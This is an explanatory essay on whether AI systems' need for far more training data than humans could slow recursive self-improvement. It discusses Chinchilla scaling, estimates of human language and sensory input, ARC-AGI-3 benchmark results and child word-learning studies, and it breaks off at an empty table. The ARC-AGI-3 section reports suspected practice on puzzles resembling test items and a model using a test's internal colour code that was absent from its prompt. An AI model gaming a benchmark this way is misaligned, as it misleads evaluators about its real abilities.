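# Does AI's need for far more data than humans limit how fast AI can improve itself?

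## What sample efficiency is and where it could slow self-improvement

Sample efficiency, also called data efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, are far less sample-efficient than humans. The most capable models, usually called frontier models, train on between thousands and about a million times as many words as a person hears or reads by adulthood. The data gap is the ratio of the data a model needs to the data a human needs for comparable skill.

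For many commercial purposes the gap is just an expense, since a company pays for the training once and then sells the result to many customers. It matters more for forecasts of recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research better. If every new skill requires a huge amount of data that people have to supply, the loop might run only as fast as they can supply it. Or the AI systems doing the research might work out how to learn from less data, which would remove that limit.

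Forecasters disagree about this by years. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, one camp expects automated researchers to find a learning method as efficient as the human one within months, and expects AI to be transforming the world less than a year after it automates its own improvement. The other camp replies that much of the necessary data does not exist yet, and that collecting it will take a long time however clever the researchers are. Both broadly accept that AI needs new methods, but they differ on how soon those will come. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the wider dispute about self-improvement mainly to a lack of strong evidence, which seems right. But some of the disagreement also arises because people mean different things by "data will slow AI down". It can refer to a delay before self-improvement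 starts, slower progress while it is under way, or a delay afterwards, and an argument for one of these often does not support the others.

### Why the figure depends on what the learner knows

A learner's sample efficiency isn't fixed, because it depends partly on what the learner already knows. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) asked forty people to play a simple computer game without instructions. The players had to get a robot to a princess using ladders and platforms while avoiding hazards such as fire. They finished in just under a minute, after about 3,000 key presses. The researchers then redrew the game with meaningless textures, so that a ladder no longer looked like a ladder, and gave it to forty new players, who took about two minutes and 6,500 key presses. A learning program that started with no knowledge of the world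 needed about 4 million actions for either version.

People were about 1,300 times as sample-efficient as the program on the original game and about 600 times on the redrawn one, though neither the rules nor the program had changed. In a larger game, which was too hard for the program, the researchers hid all the cues about objects at once, and people's average time rose from about 2 minutes to 20.

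*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay, argues that most of the famous comparisons between human and AI sample efficiency are unfair. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent nearly two decades seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do, and the essay counts those years as training data. On this view, a figure for sample efficiency means little without an account of what the learner knew at the start.

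That is hard to dispute, but it does not explain the whole gap. A factor of 600 remained in the redrawn game, and we cannot tell from the experiment how much of that comes from knowledge the players kept, such as that things fall, and how much from a better way of learning. The researcher Steven Byrnes, replying to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, proposed a fairer test in which an existing general-purpose algorithm gets the equivalent of eighteen years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then thirty hours in a real car. He thinks no current algorithm would learn to drive like a person this way. The essayist conceded that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, but doubted that they will be exotic.

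### How a frontier model learns

A language model is a very large network of adjustable numbers called parameters. It learns in stages that use different kinds of data.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model goes through a huge body of text, predicting each next token, a unit that averages a little less than one English word. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the actual next token more likely. It does this trillions of times. The text is mostly web pages, books and computer code that people wrote for their own reasons. It is cheap and covers many subjects, but companies have already used most of it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an era in which almost the entire internet has gone into pretraining, so newly generated data has become useful.

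The model then goes through reinforcement learning (RL). It makes many attempts at a task, and each one is checked by a verifier, a program or procedure that determines whether the attempt succeeded, such as a test suite for code or a proof checker for mathematics. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters towards the attempts that scored well. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggests thinking of RL as a way to manufacture data, in which the company uses computation to generate and check attempts until it finds good examples, then trains the model to reproduce them.

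RL therefore needs less human text than pretraining, but it needs other things that can be scarcer. Somebody has to supply tasks with a reliable verifier. The model also needs some chance of success at the start, because if every attempt fails there is nothing to reinforce. Companies secure that chance by paying human experts for worked demonstrations. RL also takes a lot of practice. Patel notes that a common RL method has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

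In-context learning happens later, when someone uses the finished model. The user puts examples, instructions or documentation into the prompt, and the model picks up the task from them without any change to its parameters. For example, a frontier model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface correctly after reading the manual once. Models come closest to human sample efficiency here, and the game experiment suggests this is because they already have a great deal of knowledge by this stage. In-context learning still has large weaknesses. One is that the next session starts from the same place unless the company trains the model on what happened or saves notes for it to read.

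A company that runs short of human data can also try to make its own. Synthetic data is training data produced by a model or program rather than recorded from people or the world. In self-play, a system learns by playing against copies of itself or by attempting games or tasks it sets itself. A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what will happen next, which a system can use to plan or practice. All of these could reduce the need for fresh human or real-world data without helping the system learn more from each example, so a claim about sample efficiency depends on which data are counted.

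### What more data buys

For pretraining, researchers can put rough numbers on the value of data. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and its amount of training data. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. People call it the Chinchilla law, after a model in the same paper:

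L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from its limited training data. A and B scale these two extra errors, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

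*Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) lists the original fit's values as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, these give a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Neither more data nor more parameters can bring the loss below E. More data shrinks only the last term, and halving it takes about twelve times as many tokens. More parameters shrink only the middle term, and halving it takes nearly eight times as many parameters.

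Bigger models would need less data, but the formula implies a limit to the saving. This matters for the data gap because human brains have far more connections than current models have parameters. In a model with the best balance of size and data for its computing budget, the size penalty is about 0.8 times the data penalty. With infinitely many parameters, the size penalty would vanish, so the data penalty could grow by a factor of 1.8 at the same loss. With β at 0.28, the model would then need roughly a ninth of the data. Patel makes the same calculation, rounds it to a factor of ten, and concludes that size alone cannot account for a gap of thousands or more.

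The formula's exact constants are uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, estimated A at 482 with a standard error of about 125, and its constants as a set differed from the published ones by far more than chance would explain. The practical advice on balancing model size against data has held up better, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed it.

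A deeper worry is that the formula treats model size and data as independent. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that they interact: increasing both together helps more than the plain sum predicts. Its version of the formula raises the sum of the two penalties to a further power, k, before adding E. For models larger than any in the fit and trained on more data, this cut the average prediction error from 5.2% to 0.7% on one set of training runs, but it barely helped on another. The constants differ in this version, so the factor of nine could change. But because the new exponent applies to the whole sum, parameters trade for data by the same algebra as before, and even an infinitely large model would still need data.

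The law also has a narrow scope. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that the law assumes the model sees each piece of text exactly once. The law describes one family of learning methods, so it cannot rule out a better one. It also predicts next-token error in pretraining, which is not a close measure of research skill.

### The loop, and where data could hold it up

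Forecasts of recursive self-improvement differ in their details, but most of them have a loop like this in the middle:

1. A company trains a model that can do a useful share of AI research, such as writing code, designing experiments and interpreting the results.
2. It runs many copies of the model as researchers. They propose changes to the learning method, the design of the network or the training data, and test them in small training runs.
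3. The company trains a new model using the changes that worked, partly on data and practice tasks that the old model produced.
4. The new model takes over the research. If it is enough of an improvement, the next round goes faster.

A software intelligence explosion is the case where progress accelerates in this way through better algorithms and data alone, with roughly fixed computing hardware.

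The last step depends heavily on the word "enough." Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, lists what the story assumes, which is that the loop is closed, each round yields a bigger improvement than the one before, and friction does not cancel the gains. He expects that friction will cancel them, mostly for reasons that have little to do with data. For example, thousands of similar agents working on one problem will tend to repeat each other, and people will still decide who gets the expensive computers. Closing the data gap would not by itself make the loop fast.

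Tom Davidson's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) identifies three points at which a lack of data could slow self-improvement. The earliest is before AI research is automated. There is plenty of code to learn from, but much less data on how good researchers decide which experiments to run. If skills learned through RL keep transferring poorly to new tasks, companies may have to create data for most parts of the research job, by recording researchers' screens or building large numbers of practice tasks. This could cause a long delay, because people would still be setting the pace of research. *Data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* makes this point about *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, in which most of the wait for transformative AI comes before the first superhuman coder, while research is still slow and human-driven.

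A lack of data could also slow self-improvement once AI systems start inventing their own research methods. Today's models learned existing methods from a huge amount of human-written tutorials, discussions and code. A newly invented method has no such material to learn from, so a model that needs many examples may use it less well than the methods it learned from people.

Poor sample efficiency could also slow the spread of AI's abilities to other work. A system superb at AI research might lack the knowledge to run a chip factory or negotiate a contract, and for many jobs nobody has recorded the steps a competent worker takes. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that better sample efficiency does not help where the relevant data does not exist.

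One of these delays can happen without the others. Davidson expects the loop to accelerate once it is running, but he also thinks data might significantly delay its start. Reed's essay is mainly about what happens after AI research is automated, so a reader could accept all of it and still expect very fast progress in AI research itself.

Poor sample efficiency would stop AI from improving itself only if it made AI research impossible to automate, or made each round of improvement take so many resources that progress stalled. Wasteful training alone would not be enough, because a company can use a huge amount of data to teach one model to do research and then run as many copies as its computers allow. Two popular answers ignore these distinctions. The first is that the gap does stop self-improvement, on the grounds that AI has improved largely by consuming more and better data, and a system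 that depends on people for its data cannot pull far ahead of them.

The other answer is that self-improving AI will close the gap before it becomes a limit. Patel says the AI companies plan to automate AI research and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. In the scenario *AI 2027*, superhuman coders arrive in March 2027 with the gap still open. By September their research has narrowed it and produced an agent about 4,000 times less efficient than the human brain, though that figure measures computation, not data. Humans show that efficient learning is possible. But the automated researchers would themselves need a lot of data to learn, and they would have to recognise a better learning method using only the tasks and data available to them.

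## Comparing a human lifetime of data with a frontier model's training data

People usually measure the data gap by counting words. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay of June 2026, Patel assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour. Someone awake for sixteen hours a day has about 105,000 waking hours by the age of eighteen, and so takes in about 210 million words. Patel rounds this to 200 million tokens. He estimates that a frontier model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

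The ratio therefore depends heavily on the model. It is 50,000 for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion, which gives 75,000, and Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on about 36 trillion, which gives 180,000. The most commonly quoted ratio, a million, would require a corpus of 200 trillion tokens. The leading American companies do not usually publish their totals, so the top of the range is partly guesswork.

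The human word count is less uncertain. Recordings from children's homes suggest a somewhat lower figure, which would widen the gap. Reading two hours a day for ten years, at 250 words a minute, would add about 110 million words, but lower the ratio by only around a third.

A bigger problem is that the two learners end up with different skills. A frontier model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about tax law, organic chemistry and medieval history, and no eighteen-year-old can do all of that. Some of those trillions of tokens go toward this breadth. The data gap is the difference in data needed to reach comparable skill, so the word count overestimates it by an unknown amount.

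### Learning to drive

Driving looks like a cleaner comparison because both learners are learning the same skill. Patel puts a teenager's practice at about 20 hours, or 600 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's robotaxis have driven about 200 million miles on public roads, about 330,000 times the teenager's total. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving system, about 17 million times the teenager's total.

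Patel accepts that the teenager's sixteen years of earlier life should count too, but still puts the difference at 1,000 to 10,000 times or more. Tesla is in that range. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours, and driving Tesla's 10 billion miles at the same speed would take about 330 million hours, or about 3,600 times as long. But Waymo's road miles would take only about 70 times as long as the teenager's waking life. Waymo reaches Patel's range only if we also count the billions of miles its software has driven in simulation.

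None of these totals measures how much data the systems needed. Cars that could already drive covered most of those miles, and a robotaxi company is aiming for a much safer driver than a teenager with 20 hours' practice. The car's computer is also small, so it can only run a small network, which needs more data to perform as well as a larger one. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters if each takes four bits. Samuel Knoche's *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes this limit as a major reason why nobody teaches a car to drive the way a person learns.

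Knoche gives about 60% odds that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-playing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied driving. If he means two years without a break, that is about 17,500 hours, which is nearly 900 times the teenager's 20 hours of practice but less than a fifth of the teenager's waking life. So the algorithm would need far more data than the teenager if we count only driving practice, but less if we also count childhood. Most arguments about the size of the data gap are over choices like this about what to count.

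### What evolution supplied

One proposed adjustment treats pretraining as the counterpart of evolution rather than childhood, because a newborn's brain is already the product of a very long evolutionary search. On this view, it is unfair to compare the model's trillions of training tokens with only the data a human takes in over a lifetime.

Patel replies that the genome is too small for evolution to have handed down anything like a trained network. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, which allows a full byte for each of its three billion letters. Since there are only four possible letters, each needs just two bits, and the total is closer to 750 megabytes. Only 1–2% of the genome codes for proteins. A frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. Patel thinks evolution probably found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, which define what the brain is trying to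 get better at.

This seems right about storage, but evolution still has a large role. A few hundred megabytes is ample room for a learning algorithm and a set of innate drives, such as curiosity, hunger and the wish for company. The programs that train language models are far smaller than that. If the human advantage comes from something so compact, human or AI researchers might find it too. But something compact could still take a long time to find, and evolution searched over an enormous number of lifetimes.

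Patel also replies that if the trillions of tokens used in pretraining only bring the model level with a newborn, or even with an educated adult, it should then need little extra data to learn further skills. But companies pay for expert data in one narrow skill after another, with at least hundreds of experts for each. Patel points out that an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language.

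This is his better argument, because it doesn't depend on what we compare pretraining with. But the companies' spending shows how much data is profitable, which may be much more than a model needs. As Patel says, a company can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions, so it will pay for a lot of data to make a model slightly more reliable. His example is also weak, because a frontier model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the manual.

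### What children see and hear

Words are a small part of what a child takes in. In 2024 the computer scientist Yann LeCun estimated that a child receives about 1,150 terabytes of visual data in its first four years, assuming 16,000 waking hours and two million optic nerve fibres that each carry 10 bytes a second. A training corpus of 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, takes up 20 terabytes. By this count, a four-year-old has taken in 57 times as much data as a model trained on that corpus.

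LeCun's rate for each fibre is probably too high. Measurements of guinea-pig retinas by Koch and colleagues in 2006 imply about 10 bits a second for a human fibre, an eighth of his figure. The two eyes also see nearly the same scene, so the second adds little information. Knoche's essay makes both corrections, counting the second eye as an extra fifth, and extends the total to age twelve. By then the child has received about 300 terabytes of visual data, about four times the 80 terabytes in a more recent training corpus of 40 trillion tokens. The ratio rises to fifteen if we count the text after compression, at about four bits per token. But this comparison favours the child, because it removes repetition from the text but not from the visual data, which includes years of looking at the same rooms.

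Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens through all the senses by adulthood, roughly a thousandth of a frontier model's training data. A hundred billion tokens over a childhood is about 260 a second, whereas the corrected figure for the eyes is 12 million bits a second. Nobody knows how many of those bits should count as one token.

Evidence from blind people suggests that the amount of sensory data may not matter much. Byrnes estimates that vision supplies more than 99% of the sensory data that reaches the brain, yet he considers people who are blind from birth, and deafblind people, about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* similarly argues that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about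 unfamiliar problems.

If someone can lose 99% of their sensory data and keep their general intelligence, then the volume of that data doesn't explain why people learn so efficiently. The senses could still matter, because a blind child handles things, moves about, and finds out what happens when a cup falls off a table, while a model trained only on text does none of this. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. This is less convincing, because signing is language and a deaf child in a signing family may get plenty of it.

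Children also choose what to look at and ask about. In theory, a learner that picks its own examples can need exponentially fewer of them, and *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* acknowledges that this could explain the entire gap. But it also notes that what children actually choose does not look like especially good data.

### Brain size

Larger models need less data, and the brain is larger than any current model. Patel compares the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, with roughly 5 trillion parameters in a frontier model. Knoche's essay compares about 150 trillion synapses with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters in Anthropic's Claude Mythos. These ratios are crude because a synapse may do more or less work than a parameter. But however we count synapses, the Chinchilla law limits how much data a larger model can save. In the earlier calculation, even an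 infinitely large model reduced the data needed only by a factor of nine. The exact limit depends on how the penalty for limited model size compares with the penalty for limited data.

In a model with the best balance of size and data for its computing budget, the last bit of computation does equal good whether it goes on parameters or on tokens. That happens when

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

so the size penalty, A/N^α, is β/α times the data penalty, B/D^β. With unlimited size, the amount of data can therefore shrink by a factor of

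(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the constants from Hoffmann and colleagues, this is 8.5. *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by Besiroglu and colleagues, puts α at about 0.348 and β at about 0.366, which gives 7.1. The two sets of constants differ a good deal, but they give similar results here.

By Patel's figures, a brain is twenty times the size of a frontier model rather than infinitely large. The same algebra then reduces the data needed by a factor of about 4.5 with the original constants and 4.1 with the newer ones. Dividing a ratio of 50,000 by either factor still leaves more than 11,000.

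The calculation assumes a well-balanced model, but many models are not well balanced. Companies often train small models on much more text than the best balance calls for, because small models are cheaper to run. Meta's smallest Llama 3.1 model has 8 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens. A model of unlimited size could perform as well with about 55 times less data according to the original constants, or about 170 times less according to the newer ones. So for small models, a substantial part of the gap is a commercial choice. But even the larger reduction would only lower Llama's ratio from 75,000 to about 440, and it requires applying the formula to models far larger than those researchers fitted it to.

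### What the learner already knows

The adjustment for prior knowledge has the most direct experimental support. Dubey and colleagues designed two games. In the larger one, players had to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. The researchers made versions that hid different kinds of cue and gave each version to 120 new players.

| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
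|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for the enemy | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| No two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these cues about objects hidden | about 20 | 40 |

Knowing specific facts, such as what a key is for, mattered less than the general expectation that things that stand out are worth investigating. Babies have a primitive notion of objects by about two months.

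The last row probably understates the effect. So many players gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1.00 to $2.25, and nobody could play for longer than thirty minutes. Several who finished said they could only do it by memorising the game. Familiar cues therefore made players at least eleven times faster. That is a large effect, but much smaller than the 600-fold advantage that remained in the simpler redrawn game. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, even they found the game extremely hard to finish, despite having played hundreds of rounds of an earlier version.

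Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, thirty people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

This explains much of the gap between an adult and a program that starts with nothing. It explains less of the gap between a person and a frontier model, whose training data mentions keys, ladders and princesses many thousands of times. A fair comparison would give the model and a person the same unfamiliar task and measure how much experience each needs.

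### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to test general intelligence, has built a benchmark of this kind. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of turn-based puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The games use only basic ideas that the designers expect everyone to have, such as objects, symmetry, gravity and that some things pursue goals. They avoid words, numbers and familiar pictures. The foundation published 25 of the games and kept 110 private.

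The score depends on how many moves the player needs. For each level, the foundation divides the number of moves a typical successful person made by the number the AI made, and squares the result. If the person took 10 moves and the AI took 100, the AI scores 1% on that level. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count, so the score measures how much experience of the game the player needed, not how much computation went into each move.

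The human benchmark is quite demanding because the reference number of moves comes only from people who completed the level. A typical member of the public would therefore score below 100%. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished every level, though ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in most games many more did.

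When the test came out in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. The November entries in ARC Prize's results table include 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. The initial 0.5% score had looked like strong evidence that AI learns new things far less efficiently than people do.

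ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra made fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games, but it found that once a frontier model has worked out a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

These results depend on how the model's memory is set up. Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. It scored 99.9% in a set-up that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a special set-up of the same kind for its 100% score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026)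 describes a similar effect on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the set-up that preserves reasoning seems better for comparing models with them.

The launch scores may have reflected trouble with the format as much as slow learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) converted five public ARC-AGI-3 games to text, replacing the grids with short strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 0.4% at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, yet it cleared every level of all five text versions, and people no longer had an advantage in the number of steps. Five games is a small sample, and the translation lost some inherently spatial puzzles. The foundation denies that reading the grid was the obstacle. It points to a hand-built set of aids that raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, although the same aids left it at 0% on another. Either way, a score below 1% did not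 mean that the models needed a hundred times as much experience as a person.

The high scores may also partly reflect practice on similar puzzles. A company can have a model generate millions of them, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. The foundation believes that this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests. While solving one of those puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's own code for colours, although the prompt had not included it. The private ARC-AGI-3 games differ from the public ones by design, which makes this kind of preparation less useful but does not rule it out. If Astra did practise on a great many similar games, its efficiency on new ones depended on a lot of earlier data. A person's efficiency arguably depends on data from childhood too, but such practice would still make Astra's result weaker evidence about tasks for which nobody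 has built practice material.

Astra used moves efficiently, but its computation was expensive. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. The human testers cost about $13 a game before bonuses.

### In-context learning as the fairer comparison

A model's parameters do not change while it plays ARC-AGI-3, so all its learning about a new game happens in context. This suggests a different way to compare models with people, matching pretraining to a person's whole upbringing and in-context learning to a person's first hour with a new task. A model uses tens of thousands of times as many words in pretraining as a person does growing up, but the best models now need less experience than people do to learn small puzzles with fixed rules in context.

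For AI research, the second pairing is often the relevant one. A researcher who joins a project has to understand unfamiliar code, read last week's results and try a method from a new paper. If a model can do these things in context, the speed of the work doesn't depend on whether the model was trained on 50,000 times as much text as human researchers have read.

But the games are a narrow test of learning. People finish most of them in a few minutes, the rules never change, and the player can tell when a level is over. A scientist takes years to learn which experiments are worth running, from feedback that is slow and often ambiguous. Nobody has shown that a model can acquire that sort of judgement in context, from the amount of experience a doctoral student gets. Companies still build many of their models' deeper skills through training, where Patel's complaint about the quantity of data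 applies. *ARC-AGI-3* similarly argues that the reasoning models of early 2026 could automate work only in fields where they had enough background knowledge and an exact way to check the answer. The newer scores show that models can now cope with unfamiliar puzzles, but not how much of that ability carries over to work without a clear end point.

### Whether a better algorithm is waiting

In their exchange about driving, Byrnes and Knoche agreed that current systems lack something but disagreed about how much. Byrnes expects the missing method to be very different from today's language models. He also guesses that human-level AI will eventually need only about one consumer gaming graphics card, even for training from scratch. He bases this guess mainly on his view of how much computation the brain performs, and only slightly on sample efficiency.

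Byrnes is also wary of results in which a system needs less data because it replays old experience or trains on imagined experience. He says these methods help engineers who are short of data but don't make the comparison with people any closer, because people mostly take in nothing new while replaying a memory.

Knoche attributes some of the data gap between humans and models to unfair comparisons and the rest to several familiar ingredients, such as learned simulators, better reward functions and ways to keep learning after training. He expects most of these to save data by using more computation on each example. He therefore doesn't see the gap as a sign of an algorithm that needs thousands of times less data and computation.

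The arithmetic gives Byrnes some support. Neither the genome nor brain size comes close to explaining why models train on so many more words than people encounter, and sensory data doesn't seem to explain it either. But the breadth of what models know could account for an unknown share of the gap, and ARC-AGI-3 fits Knoche's claim that a learner with a rich enough background can pick up new things quickly. Byrnes's guess about cost has no direct evidence behind it, because nobody has built the algorithm he has in mind.

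If Byrnes is right, recursive self-improvement could speed up very suddenly, because automated researchers could make a single discovery that removes the need for huge datasets and greatly reduces the computation needed for training. If Knoche is right, they would close the data gap piece by piece, and most of the pieces would require more computation. In a software intelligence explosion the hardware stays roughly fixed, so that computation would have to come from the same supply that runs the researchers and their experiments.

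## Language models trained on as many words as a child hears

A more direct way to study the data gap is to train a language model on only about as many words as a child hears and see how its learning differs from the child's. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) compared how vocabulary grows in toddlers and in small language models as they take in more words. It found that children learn more from each additional word as they get older, while the models learn from new text at a steady rate.

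### Filling buckets

Frank, who studies language development at Stanford, starts from an older picture of word learning. In it, each word is a bucket, and every time a child hears the word, a drop falls in. The child has learned the word when the bucket is full. Words with abstract meanings or difficult sounds have bigger buckets.

In the simplest version every drop is the same size. Frank lets the drops grow as the child gets older, and an exponent called κ (kappa) sets how quickly. In his model, the log-odds that a child says a particular word at an age of t months are

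ξ + κ · log(t/18) + log H − δ

Here ξ is how efficiently the child learns at 18 months, H is the number of waking hours in a month, and δ is the difficulty of the word. If κ is 1, the odds grow in proportion to the child's age, so each word heard counts equally. If κ is more than 1, later words count for more.

This reading of κ assumes that children hear about the same amount of language each month. Transcripts of 42 children from two earlier studies give a typical rate of 1,537 words an hour, or about 561,000 a month if the child is awake for twelve hours a day. In four other sets of recordings, Frank found no significant change in the hourly rate between 8 and 36 months. The rate varies a lot between children, and a child one standard deviation above the typical rate hears about 1.7 times as many words. At the typical rate, a child hears about 20 million words by the age of three. Eighteen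 years at that rate would be 121 million words, a little over half of Patel's lifetime estimate.

The vocabulary data come from checklists on which parents mark the words their child says. Frank used five datasets (three in American English, one in Norwegian and one in Japanese) covering 1,841 children. Each child had at least three checklists, completed at different ages. The estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3.

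Those are very large exponents. An average child might have a 10% chance of saying a particular word at 18 months. By 24 months, the child has heard a third more language. If κ were 1, the chance would rise only to 13%. With κ at 10.6 it rises to 70%, and with κ at 13.3 to 84%. When Frank forced κ to be 1, the best-fitting model predicted that children would learn the words on the checklist at ages from 5 months to 21 years. The accelerating model predicted ages from 14 to 35 months, much closer to what parents report.

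### The same measurement on language models

Frank then trained models with the same design as GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on transcripts of conversations with young children. He made 18 training sets, ranging from half a million words to 24 million, roughly the number a three-year-old has heard, and trained ten models on each. For 609 words from the checklists, he measured each model's surprisal, which is higher when the model gives the word a lower probability, in conversations left out of the training data. He fitted a curve to the fall in surprisal as the training data grew, and the slope of that curve corresponds to κ. The slope was near 1 for the models. He got the same result when he tracked a single model through its training.

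Frank describes this as "constant proportional returns." Each doubling of the data removed about a fifth of the error above the Chinchilla law's unavoidable minimum, whether the model had been trained on one million words or ten million. Halving the avoidable error therefore always takes about nine times as much text. On an equivalent measure, children's returns rose as they got older. The checklist's ceiling accounts for some of that rise, but it could not by itself produce returns as high as the children's.

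The comparison calls for caution because it relies on parents' reports of what a child says. A toddler may understand a word long before saying it, so some of the acceleration could be children becoming more talkative. Frank also says his evidence is how well his model fits the data. Nobody changed what the children heard to test whether their learning sped up as the model predicts.

The size of κ also depends on how the model treats chance. Suppose a child needs about 40 clear encounters with a word before saying it, every encounter counts equally, and they come at random. Luck mostly averages out over 40 encounters, so the odds of the child saying the word would climb steeply within a few months. Frank's formula would then give a κ of about 11 even if the child's learning did not accelerate. A language model's surprise falls gradually, without such a threshold, so the same averaging would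 not steepen its curve. Children's learning probably does accelerate. Frank points out that a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. But the speed-up may be much smaller than a κ of 11 suggests.

*Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Kuznetsova-Fantoni, 2026), a news story in the Russian science magazine N + 1, describes a possible counterexample, a network trained on recordings of a thousand days of the speech around infants. Its vocabulary grew in step with real children's. This would not refute Frank by itself, because vocabulary growth can speed up even when every hearing of a word adds the same amount toward learning it, if many words happen to be learned at around the same time.

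### Why children might speed up

Frank offers two explanations, which have different implications for AI. One is that children's brains mature. Memory and processing speed improve a great deal in the first three years, so an older child may catch more of each sentence. *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood* (Frank, Zettersten and colleagues, 2026) pooled data from many studies and found that word recognition keeps improving from infancy to age five and is closely linked with early vocabulary. The link could run in either direction, since knowing more words should also make speech easier to follow.

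The other explanation is that children learn to learn. They use the words and grammar they already know to work out new ones. A child who knows "cup" and sees a cup beside an unfamiliar object can guess that a new word refers to the unfamiliar object. Each word learned this way makes later guesses easier.

Frank thinks changes in the amount or order of speech are unlikely to be the cause, because the amount stays level and parents don't generally adjust their language to the child's stage. He leaves open whether richer conversation contributes.

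If the cause is maturation, an AI developer might copy it with a network that grows or changes during training. If the cause is learning to learn, the developer needs a training method in which early learning reduces the data needed for later learning. Frank's experiment cannot show which explanation is correct. A standard GPT-2 training run has no obvious equivalent of maturation.

### The BabyLM Challenge

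Frank tested one standard design. Since 2023 an annual competition, the BabyLM Challenge, has invited researchers to find better ones. Entrants train a model on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, and the organisers compare the models on the same tests. At the rate Frank measured, a child would take about fifteen years to hear 100 million words and about eighteen months to hear 10 million.

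Only part of the standard 100-million-word collection resembles what a child hears. According to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), it has 29 million words of conversation with children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from the simplified English Wikipedia, with adult dialogue making up the rest. Entrants to the challenge may also assemble their own collection. In the first two rounds, they could train on the text as many times as they liked. Since 2025 they have been limited to ten passes, partly because children don't hear everything repeated dozens of times.

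The winners mostly changed the network or the training task:

| Round | Winner | Track | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|
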